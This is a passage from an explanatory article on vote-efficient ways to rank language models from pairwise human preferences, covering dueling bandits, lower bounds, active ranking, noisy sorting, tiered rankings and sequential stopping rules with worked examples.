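If the algorithm had picked Y as champion, X would have been the challenger, so the vote would have gone to the same pair. If X and Z don't meet again, the bonus for that pair grows until Z qualifies again at around round 2,550. These repeated checks suit an algorithm that runs forever. Zoghi and colleagues prefer to run it that way because nobody then has to guess in advance how many votes the search will need.

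### One round of Double Thompson Sampling

Wu and Liu's algorithm chooses models by drawing plausible win rates at random. It describes its uncertainty about each pair with a beta distribution, which narrows as votes accumulate. With the same record, a round could go like this:

1. The algorithm counts how many rivals each model could beat according to the upper bounds. X and Y could each beat two and Z could beat one, so it keeps X and Y.
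2. It draws a plausible win rate for every pair. Suppose it draws 0.53 for X over Y, 0.72 for X over Z and 0.59 for Y over Z. In this draw X beats two models and Y beats one, so X is the first model.
3. It makes fresh draws for the others against X, say 0.47 for Y and 0.33 for Z. X against itself counts as 0.50, which is the highest value, so the algorithm pairs X with itself.

If X has won 56 of 100 votes against Y, Y's fresh draw exceeds 0.5 only about one time in nine, so nearly 90% of the rounds that start with X would pair it with itself. An evaluator should therefore forbid such pairings, as Saxena and colleagues did in their simulations. The algorithm would then choose Y, which has the next highest draw.

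The first step keeps the algorithm from repeatedly picking a model like B in the earlier table, which beats weak rivals easily but narrowly loses to the best model.

Wu and Liu proved that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds if a Condorcet winner exists and no pair is exactly even. If several models tie as Copeland winners, the algorithm tends to explore all of them, and *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) notes that its regret rises with the number of tied winners.

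*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) compared the two algorithms on a related problem, choosing the best instruction for a language model from a pool. The pool started with 50 candidates and grew during the search. On four question-answering tasks, averaged over 30 runs, Double Thompson Sampling found better instructions sooner than Relative Upper Confidence Bound or random selection of pairs. A language model cast all the votes, so the experiment provides some evidence about which algorithm searches faster but little evidence about how many human votes either one needs.

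### The minimum number of votes

To rule out a model as the Condorcet winner, any algorithm needs a minimum number of votes between that model and one that beats it. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) showed that this minimum is inversely proportional to d, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the pair's win rate and one half, so closer pairs need more votes. The divergence measures how much evidence against an even match each vote gives on average. For close pairs it is about 2δ², where δ is again the distance between the win rate and one half.

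Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, derived the matching result for naming the best model. If all battles cost the same and the chance of a wrong answer must not exceed ε, the average number of votes is at least

ln(1/(4ε)) × Σ 1/d ≈ ln(1/(4ε)) × Σ 1/(2δ²).

The sum has one term for each model other than the best. Suppose four models score 2, 10, 30 and 100 Arena points below the best, and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of error.

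| Rival's gap to the leader | Leader's win rate | Minimum votes | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50.3% | 97,100 | 95.7% |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 3,890 | 3.8% |
| 30 points | 54.3% | 430 | 0.4% |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 40 | 0.04% |

About 96% of the roughly 101,500 votes go to comparisons with the nearest rival, and the other three rivals together need fewer than 4,400. These are minimums for a method that isn't given the gaps in advance, and practical methods need more. The standard fixed-size test described earlier takes 237,000 votes for a 2-point gap alone.

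Dueling bandits save votes by avoiding pairs that don't help identify the best model, which take up many of the votes in an evenly sampled leaderboard. But once only two close models remain, choosing pairs cleverly can't reduce the number of votes needed to tell them apart.

If the November scores are accurate, the formula gives a minimum of about 15,600 votes to show that Gemini 4 Carbon is the best of the top ten. About half of these would go to battles with Gemini 4 Argon, which is 7 points behind. But Carbon's score is uncertain by ten points, and if its true lead over Argon were only 2 points, the minimum would exceed 100,000 votes.

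Sometimes ruling out a model takes fewer votes if it faces an opponent other than the leader. Komiyama and colleagues give an example in which the best model beats three others 60% of the time, while each of those three beats one of the other two 90% of the time, in a cycle. Ruling out any of the three takes about one-eighteenth as many votes against the model that beats it 90% of the time as against the best model.

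### Track-and-Stop

Track-and-Stop is an algorithm that tries to divide votes in the proportions that the lower bound implies. Garivier and Kaufmann introduced it in 2016 for options with numerical rewards. Gharat and colleagues adapted it to battles between language models that cost different amounts to run. Their version works as follows:

1. It shows every pair once.
2. Before each new vote, it treats the observed win rates as the true ones and calculates the ideal division of the budget. For each model that isn't the current leader, it finds the opponent that can rule the model out most cheaply, and it assigns more of the budget to models that are hard to rule out.
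3. If any pair has fewer than √t votes by round t, it shows the pair with the fewest votes. Otherwise it shows the pair that is furthest below its ideal number.
4. It adds up the evidence that each model loses to others, and stops when every rival has enough more of this evidence against it than the leader does.

The √t rule protects against early bad luck, but it makes the method unsuitable for a large pool. The algorithm can't follow the ideal division of votes until the number of votes reaches the square of the number of pairs. That takes about 2,000 votes for ten models, which have 45 pairs, and 24.5 million votes for 100 models, which have 4,950. An evaluator with a long leaderboard has to cut it to a shortlist first.

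Model prices can change which pairs the algorithm chooses. In one example, model 1 wins 63% of its battles with model 2 and 65% with model 3, and model 2 wins 60% of its battles with model 3. If all three cost the same, the best plan compares model 1 with each of the others. If model 1 costs four times as much as the others, the best plan no longer compares it with model 3, because losing to model 2 is enough to show that model 3 isn't the best. The plan gives 63% of all battles to models 2 and 3, the cheaper pair.

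#### Do real votes produce a Condorcet winner?

Track-and-Stop assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. Gharat and colleagues checked this on seven sets of human preferences covering text, images, video, vision and search, and found one in every set. Only three sets had a consistent order of all the models. In the vision data, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all three.

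The result supports assuming a Condorcet winner when there is a clear leader, but it is weak evidence about close races. The paper treats the observed win rates as exact and uses small groups of models, partly because the analysis required public prices. In a group of five equally good models, chance alone would make one appear to beat all the others 31% of the time. With ten such models the figure is about 2%, so the observed votes among today's top ten could easily show no Condorcet winner.

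#### How much the method saves

The main experiment used win rates and prices from four Arena datasets. Gharat and colleagues ran each method 100 times on votes simulated from these win rates, with an allowed error chance of one in ten billion. They compared their method with a version of Track-and-Stop that ignores prices, a method that explores and then verifies, and a round robin that spends equal amounts on every pair. The table gives the average cost of reaching an answer. A dash means the cost was more than ten times that of cost-aware Track-and-Stop.

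| Task | Cost-aware Track-and-Stop | Track-and-Stop ignoring prices | Explore, then verify | Round robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 2,823 | 2,931 | 13,017 | – |
| Text | 21.5 | 22.8 | – | 73.8 |
| Vision | 77.0 | 78.9 | 304 | 364 |
| Search | 1,015 | 1,079 | 9,184 | – |

Most of the saving came from adapting the choice of pairs to earlier votes. Round robin cost 3.4 times as much on text and 4.7 times as much on vision. Taking prices into account saved only another 2.4% to 5.9%, and the differences on images and vision could be due to chance. Human evaluations would probably save less this way, since the prices cover only running the models. If a rater's time costs much more than the answers, every battle costs about the same, and the method chooses nearly the same pairs with or without prices.

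The stopping rule mattered more than prices. One variant chose pairs in the same way but used simple confidence intervals to decide when to stop, and it cost 40% to 48% less on three of the tasks and 4% less on search.

The main version's stopping rule is even more cautious at ordinary error rates. For the five models in the lower-bound example and a 5% chance of error, the published formula gives a threshold of about 70, compared with ln(1/(4ε)) = 1.6 in the lower bound. The method would therefore need about 4.4 million votes, more than 40 times the minimum. Gharat and colleagues prove that their method reaches the minimum number of votes only in the limit as the allowed error approaches zero.

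### Several measures of quality at once

A buyer may care about code, mathematics and writing, and the best model for one may not be the best for another. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) look for the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model strictly beats on every measure. Suppose model A scores 60 on code and 50 on writing, B scores 55 and 58, and C scores 54 and 49. A is better than C on both measures, so C is excluded. A and B both stay, and the buyer has to decide which measure matters more.

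In their method, each vote compares two models on one measure. The method works in phases:

1. For each undecided model and each measure, it collects votes against opponents drawn at random from the whole original pool. The share of wins estimates the model's Borda score on that measure.
2. It calculates how clearly the estimates place each undecided model inside or outside the frontier, taking into account whether that model is still needed to judge others.
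3. If the clearest case passes a threshold, it accepts or rejects that model and recalculates the rest. When no case passes, it starts a new phase with more votes and a lower threshold.

The authors tested this on three sets of Arena votes, leaving out ties and "both bad" votes. They treated the frontier in the recorded data as the truth and drew simulated votes from the records.

| Dataset | Models | Measures | Undominated models |
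|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 35 | 5 | 3 |
| Search | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Vision | 12 | 8 | 3 |

Every method found the right set in all 100 runs, and the adaptive method used the fewest votes on all three datasets. A version that never dropped decided models needed 4 to 17 times as many votes, and uniform sampling with a Bradley-Terry fit needed 1.2 to 18 times as many. The uniform sampling baseline used the same thresholds as the adaptive method. A Bradley-Terry fit gets more information from each vote, so thresholds designed for it might have narrowed the difference. In a separate simulation where all the excluded models were equally hard to rule out, dropping models early saved almost no votes.

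The lack of errors also suggests the thresholds are stricter than a 5% error rate requires. Each phase halves the smallest gap the method can detect and takes slightly more than four times as many votes as the phase before. With 35 models and five measures, the method would detect a gap of about 10 Arena points only in the eighth phase. By then each undecided model would have had about 1.8 million votes on each measure. The method is therefore practical for removing clearly inferior models, but not for separating close ones.

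Adding measures also tends to leave more models undominated, because a model needs to do well on only one measure to remain so. With nine measures, five of the eight search models were undominated.

### Changing models and different raters

Dueling bandit theory usually assumes a fixed set of options with fixed win rates. On a public leaderboard, new models keep arriving, and the mix of prompts and voters changes.

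The algorithms handle new models well. Relative Upper Confidence Bound gives a pair with no votes the highest possible upper bound, so a new model immediately becomes the challenger to whichever champion the algorithm picks. *DUEL-EVOLVE* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted Double Thompson Sampling to a growing pool of candidate answers, using votes from a language model. It replaced the separate estimate for each pair with a single Bradley-Terry fit, so that a new answer's first few battles also help to place it against answers it hasn't been compared with. The guarantee about naming the right winner is harder to keep, because a new model might be better than the one the evaluator was about to name. Shan and colleagues leave changing pools to future work.

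Retirement causes a different problem, because an efficient search compares most rivals only with the leader and so provides little information about the order of the rest. Suppose the evaluator has collected the minimum numbers of votes in the earlier table and the leader is then retired. The models in second and third place are 8 points apart, but the votes measure that gap only to within about 11 points. An evaluator who expects the leader to be retired soon should use some votes to compare the runners-up.

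Raters may also disagree about which model is best. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer model A in 60% of battles, and the other 40% prefer model B in 60% of battles. A wins 52% of all votes, but 40% of raters would be better off with B. More votes would measure the 52% more precisely but wouldn't help those raters. Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, therefore use a dueling bandit to find the best model for one user, within limits on money and the number of rounds. Their system updates its estimate of what the user wants after each vote and accepts short remarks, such as a request for a cheap model. One person can cast perhaps a few dozen votes, so this approach can find large differences in how well models suit that person, but not small differences in quality.

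### Accepting a model that is nearly the best

The evaluator can save far more votes by accepting a model that is close enough to the best. Yue and colleagues contrast their problem with an older version in which the algorithm only has to find an option within a chosen distance of the best.

Suppose the evaluator of the five models will accept any model within 3 points of the best. To choose the leader, they need only show that it isn't more than 3 points worse than any rival. Since the leader is 2 points ahead of its nearest rival, the votes have to rule out a result 5 points away from the truth instead of 2. This divides the number of votes needed for that pair by (5/2)² = 6.25. The minimum number of votes for all four rivals falls from about 101,500 to about 18,000, or to about 4,000 with a tolerance of 10 points.

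Most buyers would care more about a difference in price or speed than about a 2-point lead. A company that publishes a ranking has a stronger reason to determine which model is first, but it can also report a tie.

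## Putting all the models in order

A full ranking has to separate every pair of neighbors, so most of the votes go to the closest neighbors, wherever they are on the list. In the earlier five-model example, the rivals trail the leader by 2, 10, 30 and 100 points, so the gaps between neighbors are 2, 8, 20 and 70 points. Applying the same minimum-vote formula to each pair of neighbors gives about 104,000 votes for the full order. That is only slightly more than the 101,500 needed to identify the winner, because the closest pair is at the top.

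If the gaps were in reverse order, the leader would be 70 points ahead and the last two models would be 2 points apart. Finding the winner would then take at least about 210 votes, but finding the full order would still take about 104,000, with almost all the extra votes going to deciding which model is last.

### Active ranking by Borda score

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, rank models by Borda score, the average win rate against all the others. The evaluator first decides how to divide the list. Groups of one model each give a full order, and a group of three followed by everyone else gives a top three. The algorithm then works in rounds:

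1. Each undecided model meets one opponent, drawn at random from all the other models, including those already placed.
2. The algorithm updates the undecided model's share of wins, which estimates its Borda score. The vote doesn't count towards the opponent's share.
3. It sorts the undecided models by their shares.
4. It places a model in a group, and stops collecting votes for it, once the model's share is far enough below the group above and far enough above the group below.
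5. It ends when it has placed every model.

With n models, an allowed error chance of ε and t rounds so far, "far enough" means a distance of

4 × √( ln(125n × ln(1.12t) / ε) / t ).

Drawing opponents from the whole list keeps the average win rate being estimated for each model fixed. If the undecided models met only each other, their average win rates would shift as models left that group.

The number of votes a model needs is roughly proportional to 1/g², where g is the gap in Borda score between the model and the nearest group it doesn't belong to. Heckel and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors when all win rates lie between 37.5% and 62.5%. The algorithm uses fewer votes than equal sampling when it can stop sampling models far from any group boundary early. There are many such models in a search for the top three on a long list, but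 none in a full ordering of evenly spaced models, where the algorithm stops sampling all the models at about the same time and saves few votes.

The guarantee also requires many votes. For ten models spaced 10 Arena points apart and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 800,000 rounds, or eight million votes. Heckel and colleagues call their constants very conservative, and the smaller margin they used in simulations would reduce the total to about 340,000 votes. That is still about four times as many as the evenly sampled board of ten models needed earlier, although that board gave much weaker protection against mistakes.

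### How much the Bradley-Terry assumption saves

Active ranking doesn't assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds. An algorithm that knew it held exactly might be expected to need far fewer votes, but Heckel and colleagues proved that it can save at most a logarithmic factor. Their proof covers algorithms that choose pairs in the light of earlier votes and must get every group right with a stated probability. It assumes independent votes that always pick a winner, and win rates that stay away from 0% and 100%. If all win rates lie between 37.5% and 62.5%, a spread of about 89 Arena points, any such algorithm needs on average at least

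0.164 × ln(1/(2ε)) × Σ 1/g²

votes, even if Bradley-Terry is exactly right. If win rates range from 25% to 75%, the constant falls to 0.07, which leaves more room for savings.

This is consistent with the large benefit of indirect votes described earlier, because a Borda score already pools all of a model's votes. When every pair has the same number of votes, a Bradley-Terry fit and a simple count of wins put the models in the same order. The assumption helps much more when the alternative is to test each pair separately.

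"At most a logarithmic factor" describes how the number of votes needed grows with more models and smaller gaps between them. In a particular evaluation, one method could still need several times as many votes as another.

The result does not cover near-certain outcomes, but outcomes between frontier models are far from certain. If the better model always won, sorting could order n models with about n log n comparisons, while active ranking would need about n² log n.

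Avoiding the assumption makes the method more robust. Heckel and colleagues took ten models that followed Bradley-Terry and replaced some of the win rates with random numbers. Active ranking kept finding the best model, but two algorithms designed for more regular preferences failed more and more often.

However, active ranking has performed poorly on recorded preferences. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes its own method combining sorting with a choice of prompts, replayed three datasets. On each one, active ranking used more of the available judgments than any of the sorting methods (52% to 73%), and its order agreed least with the data.

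### Sorting eight models

Sorting algorithms save comparisons by inferring some results from others. If A beats B and B beats C, they place A above C without comparing the two. Merge sort first sorts short lists, then repeatedly merges two sorted lists by comparing the top remaining model of each. Suppose that eight models, A (the best) to H (the worst), start in the order D, A, G, F, C, H, B, E, and that every comparison gives the right answer.

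| Lists merged | Pairs compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D and A | D–A | A, D |
| G and F | G–F | F, G |
| C and H | C–H | C, H |
| B and E | B–E | B, E |
| A, D and F, G | A–F, D–F | A, D, F, G |
| C, H and B, E | C–B, C–E, H–E | B, C, E, H |
| A, D, F, G and B, C, E, H | A–B, D–B, D–C, D–E, F–E, F–H, G–H | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |

The sort compares 16 of the 28 possible pairs, but those 16 include all seven pairs of neighbors in the ranking. Any correct sort must compare neighbors directly, because no third model ranks between them through which their order could be inferred.

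If neighboring models are 10 points apart and each pair gets the number of votes that the sample-size formula gives, the sort takes about 80,000 votes. Testing all 28 pairs would take about 90,000. The sort skips 43% of the pairs but saves only 11% of the votes, because both methods test the seven pairs of neighbors, which take 66,500 votes.

The standard theory of noisy sorting can make the task look easier than it is, because it often assumes the same error rate for every comparison. Under that assumption, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) gives the exact number of votes needed for long lists. If each vote is wrong 10% of the time, sorting n models takes about 2.3 × n log₂ n votes. If each vote is wrong 48.6% of the time, as in a comparison between models 10 points apart, the multiplier rises from 2.3 to about 2,100. With real models, the error rate is higher for pairs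 that are closer in the ranking, so the total depends mostly on comparisons between neighbors.

### What one early mistake does

Suppose the evaluator collects only one vote per comparison, and the first vote wrongly favors D over A. D now leads A's list. Even if every later vote is right, the sort compares B and C with D but never with A, and it returns B, C, D, A, E, F, G, H, which puts the best model, A, in fourth place.

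*Just Sort It!* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) proved a limit on this damage for quicksort, which picks a random model, compares every other model with it, and then sorts the winners and losers separately in the same way. The total number of places by which models are misplaced is at most twice the sum of the true rank distances between the wrongly ordered pairs. A and D are three places apart, so wrongly ordering that one pair in quicksort could misplace models by up to six places in total. The total is also six in the merge sort above, where A falls three places and B, C and D each rise one.

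One remedy is to make each comparison more reliable. In *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017) run merge sort but repeat each comparison until one model is clearly ahead or the votes reach a cap. At the cap, the model with more wins ranks higher. The final ranking may put nearly equal models in the wrong order, but with high probability it places no model above one that beats it by more than a chosen tolerance. Small errors can add up as lists merge, so each comparison gets only part of the tolerance, which is a third for eight models because they need three levels of merging. For a tolerance of 10 points and a 5% chance of failure, the cap is about 170,000 votes per comparison, though easy pairs need far fewer.

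The method relies on two assumptions, both weaker than Bradley-Terry. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A's lead over C, measured as its win rate minus 50 percentage points, must also be no larger than A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Without any assumptions of this kind, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models, as if the evaluator had to check every pair.

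The evaluator also has to divide the allowed chance of error among the comparisons. A merge sort of eight models makes at most 17 comparisons, so allowing each a 0.29% chance of error keeps the chance of any error below 5%, even though earlier results determine which pairs are compared later. The number of votes needed per comparison grows only with the logarithm of one over the allowed chance of error, so each comparison needs about twice as many votes as it would at 5%, or a little over three times as many when sorting 100 models.

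Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues allow a larger chance of error on close pairs, which take more votes to decide and where a mistake does less harm. In their replays, this required up to about 40% fewer judgments than allowing the same chance of error for every pair, and agreed with the data about as well.

### Repeating the sort and fitting scores

Maystre and Grossglauser instead collect one vote per comparison, repeat the whole sort until the vote budget runs out, then discard the resulting orders and fit Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes. An early mistake then counts as only one vote among many. The fit also uses indirect evidence, which separate tests don't use. In the eight-model example, an evenly sampled board with a Bradley-Terry fit would need about 66,500 votes to measure every 10-point gap, fewer than the sort's 80,000.

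In a test on preferences among 100 kinds of sushi, one complete sort took slightly under 1,000 comparisons. After that, repeated sorting was as accurate as methods that calculate the most informative next pair. It chose 10,000 pairs in a fraction of a second, while the other methods took hours. In a simulation based on votes about 6,120 animated images, repeated merge sort needed about half as many comparisons as choosing pairs at random to reach the same accuracy.

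Always choosing the two items with the closest estimated scores worked less well. On the sushi data, more and more of its votes went to a small set of pairs that were hard to tell apart, and its results worsened relative to the other methods.

Like other ways of avoiding lopsided pairs, sorting should save far fewer votes among frontier models. When neighboring models are 10 points apart, a single vote between them is almost a coin toss, so each sort puts the models in a nearly random order.

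### When preferences form a cycle

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no order is consistent with all three results, but a sort still returns one. Starting from A, B, C, merge sort compares B with C, then A with B, and returns A, B, C. Starting from B, C, A or C, A, B, it also returns the order it was given. The winner therefore depends on the starting order, even though every comparison was right. More votes per comparison wouldn't help, because each sort skips the third comparison, which would reveal the cycle.

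Borda scores don't depend on the starting order. If three models beat each other in a cycle by the same margin, all three tie at 50%, and active ranking never finishes. A Bradley-Terry fit also returns scores, but in a cycle they can depend on how often the evaluator sampled each pair.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found many cycles in recorded votes, but a ranking can still be useful despite them. On 46 models from Arena, the Bradley-Terry order agreed with 62.6% of preferences, averaged over pairs. Picking the majority winner separately for each pair would give 63.7%, so using a single ranking lowered agreement by only about one percentage point.

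### Partial orders and tiers

A partial order ranks one model above another only where the votes support it, and leaves other pairs unranked. This is often the most that the data justify. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, in a large set of human preferences, many apparent differences in rank were not statistically distinguishable. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that tests pairs as human votes arrive and can also be used to find only the top k models.

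Tiers make a partial order easier to read. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) puts a model in the first tier if no other model is demonstrably better. A model goes in the second tier if at least one model is demonstrably better, and drops to the third if one of those better models is itself demonstrably worse than another model.

The November top ten form two tiers if their errors are independent and the evaluator divides a 5% false-alarm rate among the 45 pairs. Only 12 pairs are clearly separated. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each beat the six models in fifth to tenth place, which make up the second tier. The first tier also includes Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder, which don't clearly beat any model but are there because no model clearly beats them. Claude Opus 5.5's losses to Carbon and Argon are borderline, so a few more votes could move it into the first tier.

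An evaluator who fixes the tier sizes in advance can use active ranking, which needs clear gaps only at the boundaries between tiers. But a badly placed boundary, such as one between the tied third and fourth places in November, can require a very large number of votes. Choosing the tier sizes from the data avoids this problem.

Khosravi and Huo tested their method on 395 models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Halfway through the exam, the method had settled only half of the true differences among the top twenty models, which formed about three tiers. Deciding whether each of the 395 models was in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far from third place. Making the same decision for only the top twenty took 31%. These percentages don't apply to human votes, because the experiments used exam answers, which show how every model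 did on the same questions.

A buyer choosing among good models by price or speed needs only the first tier. A company retiring its weakest models needs to know which ones are clearly worse than the rest. A full order is needed only when something depends on each model's exact rank, such as a prize for every place. Even a researcher studying how price relates to quality can use the scores and their margins of error without settling which of two close models is better.

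## Deciding when to stop collecting votes

Besides choosing which pairs to compare, an evaluator needs a stopping rule, which determines when to end data collection and what to conclude. Watching the leaderboard and stopping once one model is clearly ahead produces far more false alarms than the stated error rate allows. Rules that account for repeated checking avoid this, and some also need fewer votes on average than a test with a fixed number of votes.

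### What repeated checking does to the error rate

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a single look at the results, after a number of votes fixed in advance. Even when two models are equal, the observed lead drifts up and down as votes come in, so each extra look is another chance for the lead to appear significant by luck. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969. The table shows how often two equal models appear significantly different at least once when looks are evenly spaced and each uses a 5% test.

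| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 200 | 42% |

If the checking never ends, the chance approaches 100%.

Khosravi and Huo measured the effect on whole rankings by simulating six equally good models answering 2,000 questions. They recalculated the standard rank intervals 200 times during each run, with a nominal error rate of 5%. The intervals were wrong at least once in 30% of runs with one common test for comparing pairs and in 51% with another. Calculating the intervals only once, at a planned point, reduced these rates to 3.3% and 3.6%.

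Repeated checking inflates error rates most when models are exactly tied. When the simulation had no ties but included some gaps of 0.4 percentage points between models, the error rates fell to 4.6% and 11.7%. But the top of a human-preference leaderboard has many near-ties, so evaluators should expect some inflation there.

Stopping at the first significant lead also exaggerates that lead. After 1,000 decisive votes, a model needs 53.1% of them to pass the usual significance test, equivalent to a lead of about 22 Arena points. If its true lead is 10 points, an evaluator who stops there will report more than twice the real gap.

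### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets an evaluator decide after every vote whether to stop. Suppose a company will replace model B with model A only if A is better. The company tests the hypothesis that the models are equal against the hypothesis that A leads by 10 points, and accepts a 5% chance of error under each.

1. If the models are equal, A wins each decisive vote with probability 0.5. If A leads by 10 points, the probability is 0.5144.
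2. A win for A is therefore 0.5144/0.5 = 1.0288 times as probable under the 10-point lead as under equality. A loss is 0.4856/0.5 = 0.9712 times as probable.
3. The company multiplies these factors together as the votes arrive. The product, called the likelihood ratio, shows how much better the 10-point lead explains the votes so far.
4. It stops when the ratio reaches 19 and concludes that A leads, or when the ratio falls to 1/19 and concludes that A doesn't.

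The limit of 19 follows from the error rates. Every sequence of votes that ends at the upper limit is at least 19 times as probable if A leads by 10 points as if the models are equal. The total probability of these sequences is about 95% if A has that lead, so it is at most about 95%/19 = 5% if the models are equal. Swapping the two cases gives the lower limit.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into a running total. Each win for A adds 0.0284 and each loss subtracts 0.0292. The test ends when the total reaches +2.944 or −2.944. If A has won 3,090 of the first 6,000 votes, the total is 2.70, so voting continues.

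The average length of the test, in votes, is the average final total divided by the average change per vote. If A leads by 10 points, the total rises by 0.000414 per vote on average. It ends at +2.944 in 95% of tests and at −2.944 in the other 5%, for an average of 2.65, so the test takes about 2.65/0.000414 = 6,400 votes on average. If the models are equal, the same calculation with the signs reversed also gives 6,400.

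If the true lead is 5 points, midway between the hypotheses, the total has no trend and reaches a limit only through random variation. Its expected square grows by about 0.00083 per vote and has to reach 2.944² = 8.67, which takes about 10,500 votes.

A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs about 13,000 decisive votes. (The earlier figure of 9,500 for a 10-point gap allowed a 20% chance of missing it.)

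| True gap | Average votes in the sequential test | Chance of needing more than 13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A leads by 30 points | 1,400 | almost none |
| A leads by 10 points | 6,400 | 9% |
| A leads by 5 points | 10,500 | 27% |
| None | 6,400 | 9% |
| B leads by 10 points | 2,400 | almost none |

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer votes on average when either hypothesis is exactly true, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues recount. But the company can't know in advance how much it will pay for votes. It also has to choose the lead it cares about before the first vote, and halving that lead from 10 points to 5 would make the test about four times as long.

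Chess programmers have used this test for more than a decade. Fishtest, the volunteer computing network that tests the chess program Stockfish, plays the current version against a version with one proposed change until the running total reaches a limit. The two hypotheses are usually only a few Elo points apart. A change that passes in fast games normally has to pass again in slower ones. Most proposed changes don't help, so rejecting them early saves a lot of computing time. Because many games are drawn, Fishtest scores games in pairs that start from the same opening with the colors swapped.

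Model evaluators face the same small gaps and frequent ties, but each result takes a person's time instead of a few minutes on an idle computer. The saving is therefore more valuable, and it is harder to collect the tens of thousands of results needed to detect gaps of a few points.

### Planned looks

An evaluator who buys votes in batches doesn't need to check the results after every vote. Group-sequential designs, which are common in clinical trials, fix a small number of checks in advance and set a stricter significance threshold at each one than a single test would need, so that the overall chance of a false alarm is 5%.

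Suppose that the evaluator plans five evenly spaced looks to detect a 10-point gap with 80% power. Stuart Pocock's 1977 design uses the same threshold at every look, 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. The evaluator may need to collect up to 11,700 votes, compared with 9,500 for a single look, but if the gap really is 10 points, the test stops after about 7,600 votes on average. The O'Brien-Fleming design starts with a threshold of 4.56 standard errors and lowers it to 2.04 by the last look. It rarely stops early, but it needs at most about 9,800 votes.

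These designs lose their guarantee if the evaluator adds an unplanned look, which makes them a poor fit for a public leaderboard. They also need a correction for the number of pairs when there are many models. Khosravi and Huo simulated a Pocock design with ten looks, used to decide which of 20 models belonged in the top three. Without the correction, it settled every model's status in 56% of runs and made a false statement in 2.7%. With the correction, it settled every model's status in only 3% of runs. Their own method, described below, did so in 99%, partly because it accounted for how few questions remained on a finite exam, an end point that human voting lacks.

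### Betting on each vote

A more flexible approach measures evidence by the wealth of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with 1 unit and, before each vote, bets a fraction of their current wealth on model A at even odds. If A never has more than a 50% chance of winning, the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large gain is evidence that A is better. Statisticians call the gambler's wealth over time an e-process.

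Here are ten votes, with 20% of the current wealth staked on A in each. A win for A multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.8.

| Vote | Winner | Wealth after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.20 |
| 2 | A | 1.44 |
| 3 | B | 1.15 |
| 4 | A | 1.38 |
| 5 | A | 1.66 |
| 6 | A | 1.99 |
| 7 | B | 1.59 |
| 8 | A | 1.91 |
| 9 | A | 2.29 |
| 10 | A | 2.75 |

To keep false alarms at 5%, the evaluator declares A better only when the wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20, so these votes are far from enough. An ordinary one-sided test would narrowly miss significance, because equal models produce eight or more wins for A in 5.5% of ten-vote samples. The wealth test requires stronger evidence because it lets the evaluator check the result after every vote.

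#### Why the guarantee holds

The proof that 20 is high enough is known as Ville's inequality. Suppose that A is no better than B.

1. If A's chance of winning is p and the stake is f, the wealth is multiplied on average by p(1 + f) + (1 − p)(1 − f) = 1 + f(2p − 1). This is at most 1, because p is at most one half.
2. The gambler's expected wealth therefore never rises above the initial 1 unit, however many votes there are.
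3. Now let the gambler quit as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and otherwise quit after n votes. Quitting early from a game that isn't favorable can't raise the expected wealth above 1.
4. The wealth is never negative. If the gambler has a chance q of reaching 20 within n votes, the expected wealth on quitting is at least 20q.
5. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%. This is true for every n, so it is also true if the voting never ends.

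The method is anytime-valid because its proof doesn't depend on how the evaluator decides when to stop. The evaluator can stop because the money has run out, or extend a test that looks promising. The evaluator can also change the size of the stake from vote to vote, as long as it is set before seeing the next result.

#### How much to stake

A poor choice of stake doesn't cause false alarms, but it can keep the test from detecting a real lead. Wealth grows fastest with a stake of 2p − 1, which is 2.88% if A leads by 10 points. With that stake, the wealth equals the likelihood ratio in Wald's test and takes about 7,200 votes on average to reach 20. With a stake of 20%, the gambler would lose about 1.5% of the remaining wealth per vote and eventually go broke, even when betting on the better model.

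Khosravi and Huo saw this happen in a simulation of six models with gaps of two percentage points between neighbors. With a fixed stake of 25%, the method identified 6.5 of the 15 true differences after 5,000 questions and only 7 after 20,000. Their default method, which averages five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%, identified 14. Evaluating frontier models on today's leaderboards would require adding much smaller stakes, because even the 3% gambler tends to lose money when one model leads by less than about 5 Arena points.

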